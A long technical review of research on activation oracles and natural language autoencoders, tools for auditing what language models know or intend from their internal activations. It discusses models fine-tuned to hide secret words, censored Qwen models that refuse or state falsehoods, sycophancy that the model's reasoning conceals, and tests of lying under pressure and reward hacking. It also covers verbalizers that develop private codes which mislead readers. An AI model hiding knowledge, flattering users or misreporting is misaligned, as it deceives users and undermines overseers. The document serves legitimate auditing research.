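Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 of these models, all made from Gemma-2-9B. They asked each model for the word, got an unhelpful reply, then gave the oracle the activations and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. An oracle that always gave the same answer could be right for only one model in 20, or 5%.

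The choice of tokens strongly affected the score. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. If the researchers had tried only the first setting, they might have concluded that this oracle could not read secret words.

Another study suggests that most of the oracle's misses were not due to missing information. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups similar activations, without using a verbalizer, and compares each group's average with the model's vectors for individual words. In 17 of 21 taboo models, at least one group that appeared only after fine-tuning had the secret word among its four closest matches. However, this method read a later layer than the oracle did, used 500 hint-giving transcripts per model, and could succeed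 with any of several groups. The word is therefore usually somewhere in the model's activations, but it may not have been in the ones the oracle received.

Some models in the same collection have a different type of secret, an extra instruction encoded in the prompt, which they follow without revealing. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, but that score isn't evidence of knowledge in the weights, since anyone who can decode the prompt can read the instruction there.

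### NLAs on fine-tuned copies

The clearest positive result comes from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. The researchers made twelve taboo models by fine-tuning each of four models separately to hide "moon", "ship" and "snow". They then applied the original model's NLA to each taboo model without retraining the NLA. The table shows how often the NLA's text contained the target model's own secret word and how often it contained one of the other secret words. It covers only token positions where the prompt was identical for all three secrets.

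| Original model | Own secret word | Another model's secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

At one token of the question "What is the secret word in this text?", the NLA wrote about moon trivia for one copy of Gemma-3-12B, definitions of "ship" for another, and snow, ice and weather for the third. This comparison is a swapped-activation control. The visible text, the verbalizer and its instructions stay the same, so only the target's weights can explain the difference.

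These percentages don't measure how often an auditor would find the secret. The researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor who reads an explanation that mentions snow, ice and weather has three candidates and no way to tell which is the secret. Reading several explanations would help, because the secret word should keep appearing.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, remove the shared text before verbalizing. They run the original model and the fine-tuned copy on the same input x and subtract one activation from the other at the same token position p:

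Δₚ(x) = hₚ(x; fine-tuned) − hₚ(x; original)

The NLA then describes this difference. Anything both models encode the same way cancels out, so the NLA has less of the prompt to recover and repeat. In tests with 20 taboo models for each of four original models, this method found the secret word for most of the taboo models. The most informative positions were in the fixed text that opens every conversation, before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model did not need to generate any tokens.

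The NLA was never trained on differences, so its text about them might have been meaningless. To test this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave it combinations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". It named the expected fourth word, here "queen", in 80% to 87% of its descriptions at the best position, and almost never named the subtracted word. The third word, here "woman", might suggest the answer by itself, so they also looked only at cases where the third word alone never produced the answer. In those cases, the combination still produced it 77% to 82% of the time.

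Taboo models are a favorable case, however. Karvonen and colleagues note that fine-tuning on one narrow task can leave unusually readable patterns in a model's activations, so they used 90% ordinary chat in the training data for their taboo models. In the Llama taboo models, the NLA named the secret at 21% of positions in the user's message, before the model had begun to reply. Knowledge a model picks up from a few documents among billions may be much harder to read.

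### Knowledge that both models share

Some models hide knowledge that nobody planted for a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3 models, which their developer trained to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, the models often refuse or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the knowledge.

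The researchers wrote 90 test questions on 12 such topics and collected more than 1,500 facts to score the answers against. The facts came from a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, so Qwen may not have learned all of them. The best evidence that Qwen has learned a fact is that the fact sometimes appears in Qwen's own answers. Casademunt and colleagues made such facts appear more often with simple methods, such as removing the chat format or giving Qwen examples of truthful answers.

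An activation oracle for Qwen3 seems like a natural tool, since an auditor could ask it what the model is withholding. When researchers tried this with prompts about Falun Gong, Tiananmen and the camps in Xinjiang, the oracle always distinguished these from harmless topics and could describe what the model was withholding.

But the oracle began as a copy of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts. When the researchers gave an ordinary copy of Qwen the written conversation and asked it the same questions, it did about as well as the oracle on most prompts and gave more detail about Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. They also asked the oracle the questions without an activation. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, it sometimes revealed more than it did with the real activations.

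The researchers suggest that training the oracle partly undid its censorship. Teaching a model to answer many questions about hidden instructions and other models' behavior may also make it more willing to discuss topics it would normally refuse. If so, the oracle, itself a Qwen model, was answering from its own uncensored knowledge of Tiananmen rather than reading the censored model's activations. Three prompts are too few to show how general this is, but the no-activation control is easy to run and would have been enough to expose the problem.

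Anthropic describes a subtler version of the problem in its summary of the activation oracle research. A target model may represent several clues about a user without representing that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might infer the user's nationality from those clues and wrongly report it as the target's belief.

### What a verbalizer's silence means

An auditor who asks about a secret and gets nothing back would like to conclude that there is no secret. How far the auditor can go depends on how often the verbalizer reports secrets that do exist. Let r be that rate, and let f be the rate at which it reports the same secret when there is none. Then, by Bayes' rule,

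odds of a secret after silence = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

An auditor might initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular secret word. If the activation oracle that found 21% of secret words never names the right word by accident, its failure to name this one should lower that probability only to about 44%.

Ten misses may be little more informative than one, because they may share a cause. The information may be absent from that layer, or the verbalizer may be unable to report that concept. If the misses were independent, and the verbalizer named a secret the target knew at 25% of positions, ten misses would lower the probability that the target knows the secret from 50% to about 5%.

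*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found this problem in activation oracles trained on activations from taboo models made from Qwen3-8B. An oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" became worse, not better, at reporting that word, though it could often still report the words that other models were hiding.

The effect was strongest for models trained only on the game that would give hints. An ordinary oracle named their secret words 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. The same-secret oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout their training but never helped them answer a training question.

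The ordinary oracle's success shows that the word was available in the activations. A probe on the affected oracles' internal states also identified the word far more often than chance, which suggests that the information reached these oracles but did not appear in their answers.

Another probe in the same study identified the secret word from the taboo models' activations almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else. But it was trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned models, so it may have learned to recognize each model rather than the word. The study had four models for each word, so training the probe on three models per word and testing it on the fourth would have given better evidence.

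The study covers one base model and five words, so we can't estimate from it how common such blind spots are. It does show that an oracle's average score can be a poor guide to r for a particular concept. An auditor who wants to rely on a verbalizer not mentioning a concept can plant that concept in a copy of the target and check whether the verbalizer reports it at the same layer and token position.

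## Identical words with different internal states

Planted facts make two models differ while they read the same words. Researchers can make a similar comparison within one model by changing what it read earlier. Suppose a model solves two versions of a problem about a swimming pool. One version gives the pool's length and width, while the other gives only the floor area, so the model lacks information it needs. In both solutions the model writes "That means we only need to". An oracle that reports the model's state should answer differently in the two cases, because the model is confused in one of them, while an oracle that only recovers the words at that position should give the same answer in both.

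Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran this test, among several others, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, with the activation oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3-32B. Activation oracles are especially prone to text inversion because of how they learn to answer questions.

### How an oracle learns to answer

Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles on a million examples of three kinds. Of these, 64,000 are LatentQA questions about the target's instructions. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review is positive, made from seven existing classification datasets. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle predicts nearby words. This last task is easy to scale up because any text can supply examples without anyone writing questions.

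The oracle's prompt contains the number of the target's layer, one placeholder token for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the experimenters add the target's activation v to the vector h that the oracle has computed at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula keeps the direction of the target's activation but rescales it to the length of the oracle's own vector, so activations from any layer have a suitable size. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h at this layer instead of adding to it, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

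This training rewards text inversion, because predicting the preceding words is text inversion and an oracle can often solve the other two tasks the same way. If it recovers the words "dull" and "lifeless" from the activations, it can classify the movie review without any information about how the target interpreted it. Karvonen and colleagues supplied only a single activation in two thirds of the classification examples, because an oracle given activations from a whole passage could have answered many of the questions by inversion.

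### The same phrase in two situations

Jakkli and colleagues wrote complete and incomplete versions of 25 problems and had Qwen3-32B solve them. They picked 54 phrases from the solutions, such as "No, because it's a", that don't reveal whether the problem was complete. They gave the oracle the activations over each phrase and asked it whether the model was missing information.

| Problem the model was working on | Source of the phrase | Oracle reports missing information |
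|---|---|---|
| Complete | Solution to the complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete | Solution to the incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the solution to the complete problem | 57% |

The difference between the first two rows disappeared when the researchers copied the phrase from one solution into the other, so that the words matched exactly. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, even though the model was working on a different problem. Without this test, the first two rows would suggest that the oracle can partly detect the model's confusion. The oracle also never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in some problems that were complete.

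This is good evidence that the oracle's answers in this test depended on the words at the probed position. It is weaker evidence that oracles cannot read this kind of state, because the activations over a few neutral words may not encode the confusion. Jakkli and colleagues could have checked this with a linear probe, but they do not report one for this test.

Bauer and colleagues later adapted the test and warned that it may be impossible for an oracle to extract the missing information. Their version is also harder in that there may be no confusion to report. The model in the original test was visibly confused, while Bauer and colleagues describe questions where the model lacks a key fact without recognizing that it does.

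The design is better for showing that the oracle fails than for showing that it succeeds. Matching the probed words rules out inversion of those words, but an activation also carries information about earlier words. The two activations over "No, because it's a" can therefore differ simply because the preceding text differs. If the oracle had answered correctly, it might have been recovering an earlier sentence in which the model complained about the missing length.

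Model organisms allow a stricter comparison because the difference can be in the weights instead of the earlier text. In one condition of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the researchers prompted taboo models to write controlled or uninformative text that gave no hint of the secret word. An ordinary oracle still recovered the words well from the models that would normally give hints. Oracles can therefore sometimes distinguish the states behind uninformative text, but this result does not show whether they can also do so for states that arise naturally while a model works.

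### A concept too faint to see in the output

Jakkli and colleagues got their clearest positive result by steering. They added a vector for the concept of a pirate to the target model's activations at strengths from 0 to 1, asked the model about its day, and gave the oracle the resulting activations. At a strength of 0.15, the model's reply was nearly identical to its normal one, and a language model that read the reply found no change. But the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". At 0.5, the model openly talked like a pirate. At 1.0, it wrote only a string of fours, and the oracle returned nothing.

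At the faint setting, the oracle evidently detected something that a reader could not see in the output. Text inversion doesn't explain this, because neither the question nor the reply mentioned the sea.

The test was easy, though. The researchers had themselves added the information to the activations, so it was certain to be there. They also tried only one concept, and the oracle had trained on similar cases, since talking like a pirate is a typical instruction in the LatentQA data. A harder test would use many concepts, including ones far from the training data.

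Jakkli and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may work like steering, by adding roughly the same vector to a model's activations whatever text the model is reading. This would explain why oracles do well on models with planted secrets but badly on ordinary models working through ordinary problems.

### Why a model is about to change course

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and sometimes interrupt themselves. For example, after a calculation ending in "-4006.", Qwen3-32B wrote "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." Someone supervising the model might want to know what prompted this recheck.

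Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such turns from 2,000 solutions to arithmetic problems, choosing turns where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. They gave the oracle the activations from a few tokens around each turn and asked it whether the model was missing information, uncertain about something or considering alternatives, and if so, what.

A language model judged about 10% of the answers both correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases where a language model could find the reason from the preceding text alone, which left about 100 turns, or 5% of the total.

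The researchers also ran two text-only baselines on 181 cases. A language model that saw only the probed words identified the reason in none of them, while one that also saw the user's prompt identified it in 51 (28%). The oracle's overall score was only 10%, yet the researchers report that it did better than both baselines. The 181 cases therefore seem to be mostly ones that the oracle had already answered correctly. If so, the baselines show how many of the oracle's successes a text reader could reproduce, but not which method would do better on new turns.

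The remaining 5% could still include lucky guesses. Many arithmetic solutions contain a step where the model might be uncertain about a minus sign, so an oracle that often mentions minus signs will sometimes be right by chance. A swapped-activation control would show how often this happens.

Jakkli and colleagues instead tested cases where the oracle had identified why the model changed course. They rewrote the model's earlier reasoning so that it would change course for a different reason, but kept the probed words the same. Many edits failed because the model no longer changed course, or did so for an unrelated reason, which left 15 usable cases. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of them, repeated its old answer in 5, and gave another wrong answer in 2.

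In one case, the model had used an algebraic identity to confirm that 17 × 23 is 391, and the oracle mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited text, the check covered only the last digit, and the oracle described the model as unsure about the result "beyond the last digit". That description is correct, but the edited text also contained the words "units digit" just before the probed tokens. In all 8 successful cases, the oracle's answer restated a keyword from just before the probed tokens.

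These answers depended on the activations, because the probed words were the same before and after the edit and only the activations could have revealed the changed reason. But the answers of an oracle that recovers nearby text would change in the same way. Distinguishing this from reporting the model's reason would require an edit that changes the reason but leaves the last few sentences intact, for example by introducing an error much earlier in the solution.

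### Reading a yes or no answer

Some information may reach the oracle without appearing in its output. Jakkli and colleagues raise this possibility about their arithmetic test, in which the oracle kept producing "10" and "12" regardless of the problem. They did not check where the correct number ranked among the oracle's candidate answers, so it may have been close to the top.

Bauer and colleagues make a similar point about yes-or-no questions, using the example of sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user. Jakkli and colleagues had tested for this with everyday ethical dilemmas from the Scruples dataset. They found about 200 prompts where Qwen3-32B reliably changed its judgment when the user expressed a preference, and built a small test from 10 prompts with the preference and 10 without. The model's written reasoning defended the new judgment without mentioning the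 user, and the oracle barely distinguished the prompts with a preference from those without.

According to Bauer and colleagues, most of this apparent failure comes from a bias toward "No" in oracles built from Qwen models. For example, an oracle might read four transcripts, two of them sycophantic, and give "Yes" a probability of 0.4 and 0.3 for the sycophantic transcripts and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others. It answers "No" every time, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. But both sycophantic transcripts received a higher probability than the other two. AUC measures this ordering regardless of the cutoff between "Yes" and "No", so the AUC here is a perfect 1.

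In Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. They report that a small change in the question's wording, from "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic", can easily shift the accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the AUC stays fairly stable.

This advice about measurement is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because their sycophancy result was already an AUC. Jakkli and colleagues report 0.60 when the oracle received activations from the model's whole response, and about 0.55 in their summary. A bias toward "No" could have lowered these values only if they were calculated from the oracle's written answers rather than a finer score. In that case, the AUC is the average of the accuracy on sycophantic transcripts and the accuracy on the others, so an oracle that always writes "No" gets 0.5. Jakkli and colleagues don't state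 which score they used.

The small size of the test may matter more. By the usual formula, an AUC of 0.60 from ten transcripts of each kind has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is barely compatible with a true value of 0.83. Model size may matter too, since Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B.

The argument is stronger against the matched-phrase test, which compared only written classifications. The oracle may have given "missing information" a slightly higher probability when the problem was incomplete, but not enough to change its answer. But a default of "No" cannot explain that test's result, because the oracle reported missing information in more than half of the complete problems.

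To tell whether an oracle with an AUC of 0.83 reads anything beyond the text, we need to compare its score with that of a reader who sees only the transcript. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) makes this comparison with a different oracle, built for Qwen3.6-27B. Its tests include a 1,500-item sycophancy test modeled on the one by Bauer and colleagues, as well as tests for lying under pressure, reward hacking (cheating to pass a coding task) and other behaviors. The oracle's AUC averaged 0.796 over five such tests, slightly below the 0.828 of a more capable language model that read only the transcript.

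In the same study, the researchers found signs that the transcript leaves out some information. They fine-tuned Qwen, the target model, to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate role, with access to everything it had computed during the conversation. It scored 0.907. Two larger models received the same training but answered questions about Qwen without access to its computations, and they scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's privileged access. But the larger models also scored well below the transcript reader, which had no such training, so the training may have lowered their scores and exaggerated the difference.

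### More activations also carry more text

Bauer and colleagues also argue that an oracle needs enough activations to work with. In their own test, an oracle for Qwen3-8B had to explain why the model was about to change course, and a judge rated the explanations for correctness on a five-point scale. According to their more detailed account, the ratings rose steadily with the number of tokens that supplied activations:

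| Final tokens given to the oracle | Mean correctness out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 2.10 |

This is relevant to the 10% success rate in the earlier test, where the oracle received activations from at most seven tokens. The reason for a change of course may be spread over dozens of tokens of reasoning, in which case an oracle given so few tokens would miss much of it.

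But a wider window also makes the text easier to recover, as Li and colleagues found with their inverters, so text inversion would produce the same rise.

To separate the two explanations, Bauer and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen3-8B the full text and asked it the same question. The oracle roughly matched this baseline with 20 tokens and exceeded it with 50. This is a modest point in the oracle's favor, but unlike the ordinary model, the oracle had been trained extensively to answer questions of this general kind.

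A fairer baseline would give a second model the same training, but with the preceding text in place of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and found that the two models performed similarly, but they aren't confident enough in the result to offer it as strong evidence. They write that if it held up across tasks, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains some information, but it would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

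Oracles trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes on the same tasks but never did significantly better. An oracle is more convenient because a researcher can ask it a new question without collecting labeled examples, but a probe may be enough for a single well-defined property.

### Questions about what comes next

To get questions that text inversion can't easily answer, Bauer and colleagues asked about text the model had not yet written. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of Qwen's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle then had to answer it from activations over the first part. They told Sonnet to choose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

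Bauer and colleagues call these two requirements targetedness and solvability. Solvability matters because training on questions with no answer in the activations teaches an oracle to guess. They suspect that many LatentQA questions have this flaw, since the questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not hold. However, Sonnet judges whether a question meets the two requirements without access to the activations.

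The researchers used these questions as training data. To measure the results, they assembled AObench, a set of eleven tests chosen to meet the same two requirements. It includes versions of the sycophancy, missing-information and backtracking tests, as well as the secret words and invented people from earlier work. In one test, the oracle has to predict which option the model would choose on an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning and demanded an answer.

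The original training recipe scored 0.244 on a scale where 0 corresponds to guessing. Replacing LatentQA with the new questions raised the score to 0.310, the largest single improvement. Further changes, including activations from five neighboring layers and a stronger injection, raised it to 0.435. It is unclear whether using several layers helps, because the conference abstract reports no substantial gain from it. Part of the improvement may also come from practice with similar material, since the new training questions and many of the tests concern the same kind of written reasoning.

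The test closest to the matched-phrase design gives the oracle activations over identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues saw a substantial improvement on this test and consider it particularly promising. Different answers show that the output depends on more than the probed words, but they can still be wrong, and an oracle can produce them by recovering different earlier text.

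The number test seems to have changed more. Jakkli and colleagues asked for the result of a calculation that the model had not yet written. AObench describes its version as predicting the numbers involved in an equation from the model's activations on that equation. An oracle might do well on this version by recovering numbers from the text.

### Vague answers and invented ones

AObench scores vagueness separately from hallucination, its term for confabulation, and both are common. Jakkli and colleagues found that 49.4% of an oracle's answers about a varied set of reasoning problems were vague or generic. A typical one was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any math problem. Other answers were specific and wildly wrong. For a problem about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as uncertain about the number of fish in a pond.

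Scoring only truth would reward vague answers, which are hardly ever false, while scoring only detail would reward specific answers even when they are false. Training can also reduce one of these problems while worsening the other. When Bauer and colleagues added the new questions, the oracle began to make more specific claims but at first hallucinated more often. With the later changes, the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Over the whole recipe, the chance-adjusted specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

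Neither figure is very reliable. The hallucination score averages four tests, including the number test, so it partly measures something other than invention. A Claude model judges vagueness, and Bauer and colleagues say they have little confidence in its verdicts. They also tried to train a better oracle using a language model's judgments as rewards, based partly on whether the oracle's answer changed when the activations came from a different context. Some scores rose and others fell, which they attribute to the difficulty of getting a judge to recognize a good answer.

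### Deciding which answers to trust

An oracle that is often wrong would still be useful if people could tell which of its answers to believe. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs frequently answers even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

One remedy is consensus sampling: asking the same question several times with some randomness and keeping an answer only if most of the samples agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on taboo models. Without any filter, the oracle produced the secret word 46.6% of the time. When they required at least 8 of 10 samples to agree, they kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. The filter discarded nearly all the wrong answers, but also roughly 60% of the correct ones.

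Checking whether samples agree only catches errors that vary between samples. An oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem is perfectly consistent, so consensus sampling still needs a swapped-activation control.

Whether agreement can serve as a probability is a further question, which Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested on four oracles from the Qwen and Gemma families. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. To measure this, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

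ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A low error doesn't show that the confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, because a method that always gave the oracle's overall accuracy as its confidence would have an error of zero. So they also measured AUC, which here is how well the confidence separates the two.

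The experiment used 20 taboo models for each oracle and 6,000 samples for each method. The table gives the range of results across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 possible words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
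| Probability of the label "very high" for confidence | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

Asking the Gemma-2-9B oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless because it wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were correct. In one example from a model hiding the word "blue", an oracle gave both a correct and an incorrect answer a confidence of 100%. Estimating confidence from agreement among samples gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

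The best method was to list the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities the oracle gave them. This improved both the accuracy and the confidence score. In free text, the oracles' wrong answers were mostly generic words such as "secret" or "password", or nothing. In a third to a half of those cases, the correct word had the highest probability among the 20 candidates. This supports the argument that written answers understate what an oracle has detected.

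It also strengthens a result that Jakkli and colleagues based on only 15 questions. They gave the oracle four possible reasons for a change of course, and it chose the right one 66% of the time. A language model that saw only the probed words was right 47% of the time, or on three fewer questions.

The choice of layer made an even larger difference. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

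*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the critics' work, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations. Torrielli and colleagues point out that with taboo models, such a run could do no better than chance, and text inversion can only produce a wrong answer. Some wrong answers copied a word from the prompt or the question, and these usually had lower confidence than correct answers.

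A confidence score is weaker evidence that an oracle is reporting the model's internal state when the answer can be inferred from the text. An oracle that infers sycophancy from the user's stated preference may still be correct, confident and well calibrated, because calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, regardless of whether the answers came from the text or the internal state.

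An auditor looking for an unknown objective also has no list of candidates to compare. Torrielli and colleagues could use five secret words whose answers they already knew to adjust the randomness of the sampling so that agreement matched accuracy on the other words. An auditor without such examples can still use agreement to decide which answers to check first, because more confident answers were more often correct on all four oracles, even where the confidence was a poor estimate of the probability of being correct.

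## Reconstruction of the activation as a measure of a good explanation

An auditor looking for an unknown objective may not know what to ask an activation oracle, and has no known answers to check its replies against. A natural language autoencoder does not need a question, and its explanations can be scored without known answers by measuring how accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the text. If a high score meant that the text was true, auditors could rely on explanations that they have no other way to check.

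### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model. One becomes the verbalizer, which explains each activation in four or five short passages. The other becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to and including the one the activation came from. The reconstructor reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned formula converts its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

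Both copies need a warm start before they can do this. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it outputs nonsense. To prepare the two models, the researchers cut texts off at random points, save the target's activation at the last token, and prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to describe which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to turn the activation into Claude's description, and the reconstructor to turn the description into the activation.

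Claude never sees the activation, so its descriptions are guesses based on the text. For example, when a passage on Korean history broke off in the middle of "Joseon", Claude wrote that the name of the dynasty had to be completed. The researchers acknowledge that relying on these guesses brings unknown biases into the explanations.

Reinforcement learning follows, and it needs no more descriptions from Claude. For the open models, each step works like this:

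1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into an estimate of the activation.
3. The training algorithm makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those with the smallest errors.
4. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations, with the real activation as the correct answer.

Write h for the real activation, z for the explanation and ĥ(z) for the estimate. The two models train to minimize

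loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the activation and the estimate. The researchers first scale every activation to a length of 1, so the loss ignores how large the activation was.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, let alone true. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction improved. To prevent this, training also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the penalty measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token have moved from those it had after the warm start. The verbalizer then maximizes

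−‖h − ĥ(z)‖² − β · KL(current verbalizer ‖ warm-start verbalizer)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the text close to the style that the verbalizer learned from Claude, though the quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

### The fraction of variance explained

A loss of 0.24 could be good or bad, depending on how much the activations differ from one another. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) therefore compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

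FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose there were only two activations, each with two numbers: (1, 0) from a text about dogs and (−1, 0) from a recipe. Their average is (0, 0), which has a squared distance of 1 from each. The verbalizer writes "dogs" for the first and "baking" for the second. The reconstructor turns "dogs" into (0.8, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40, and "baking" into (−0.96, 0.28), with a squared error of 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. The average squared error is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/1 = 0.76.

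In the experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the gains slow down. For Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

### The case for the score

The main advantage of reconstruction is that it needs no labels, so an NLA can train on any text, whereas an activation oracle needs training questions with known answers.

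Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used an NLA to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. These mentions led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They doubt they could have thought of a question for an oracle that would have led them to the same explanation.

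They also report that explanations become more informative as FVE rises. They trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and had a language model use the explanations to answer five kinds of question with known answers. Scores improved during training for all three NLAs, though some gains were small. The NLA for Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on classification questions.

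That NLA also had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this because the target models differ. For the same reason, FVE isn't a good way to compare NLAs for different models.

Within a single training run, the relationship holds best at the beginning. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the results of 12 training runs for Qwen3-8B. Scores on all of their tests improved dramatically in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving and the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words, but they got worse at conveying when a book was written or how the model might have solved a math problem.

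Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful for auditing with information more useful for reconstruction. An auditor may care about something that makes up only a small part of the activation. If a hidden objective accounts for 0.1% of the variance, leaving it out of the explanation lowers the FVE by only about 0.001.

### Looking for hidden codes

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that the reconstructor can decode but that misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the explanations and measuring how well the reconstructor still performed. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarizing the text briefly or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE substantially.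 They don't take this as clear evidence of a code, because these changes also remove information.

The tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, word order or the English language. But they could miss a code in which one ordinary idea stands for another. If the verbalizer always wrote "baking" for texts about dogs, the reconstructor might still produce an activation for dogs from a paraphrase about making bread.

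*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a test that can detect such codes. A second reconstructor, which was never trained with the verbalizer, reconstructs the activations from the same explanations. If the verbalizer uses words in their ordinary sense, the second reconstructor's output should also be accurate.

Dingeto tried this on small models that read synthetic stories and marketplace texts. A program wrote the texts by filling in the blanks of a template, so the correct description of every activation was known. All five pairs trained the standard way developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor relied on. With the independent reconstructor, the share of false statements that mattered to reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements remained useful. In one case, the code described a blank that the target model had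 not yet reached, so the activation could not have contained the answer.

These toy models show that private codes can develop, but not how common they are in NLAs for real language models. Denamganaï ran a similar check on two released NLAs by giving each one's explanations to the other's reconstructor. In a task that involved ranking descriptions of a conversation, the swapped reconstructor did as well as the original on the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B. On the explanations for Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some comparisons, which suggests that this NLA relies partly on private conventions.

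### Deleting and changing single claims

An explanation without codes can still contain false claims. If false claims made reconstruction worse, or at least didn't help, researchers could use the reconstructor to find them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the NLA for Opus 4.6. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims and check each one against the text. They then deleted the claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased.

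Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. But these are averages over noisy results, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any individual claim.

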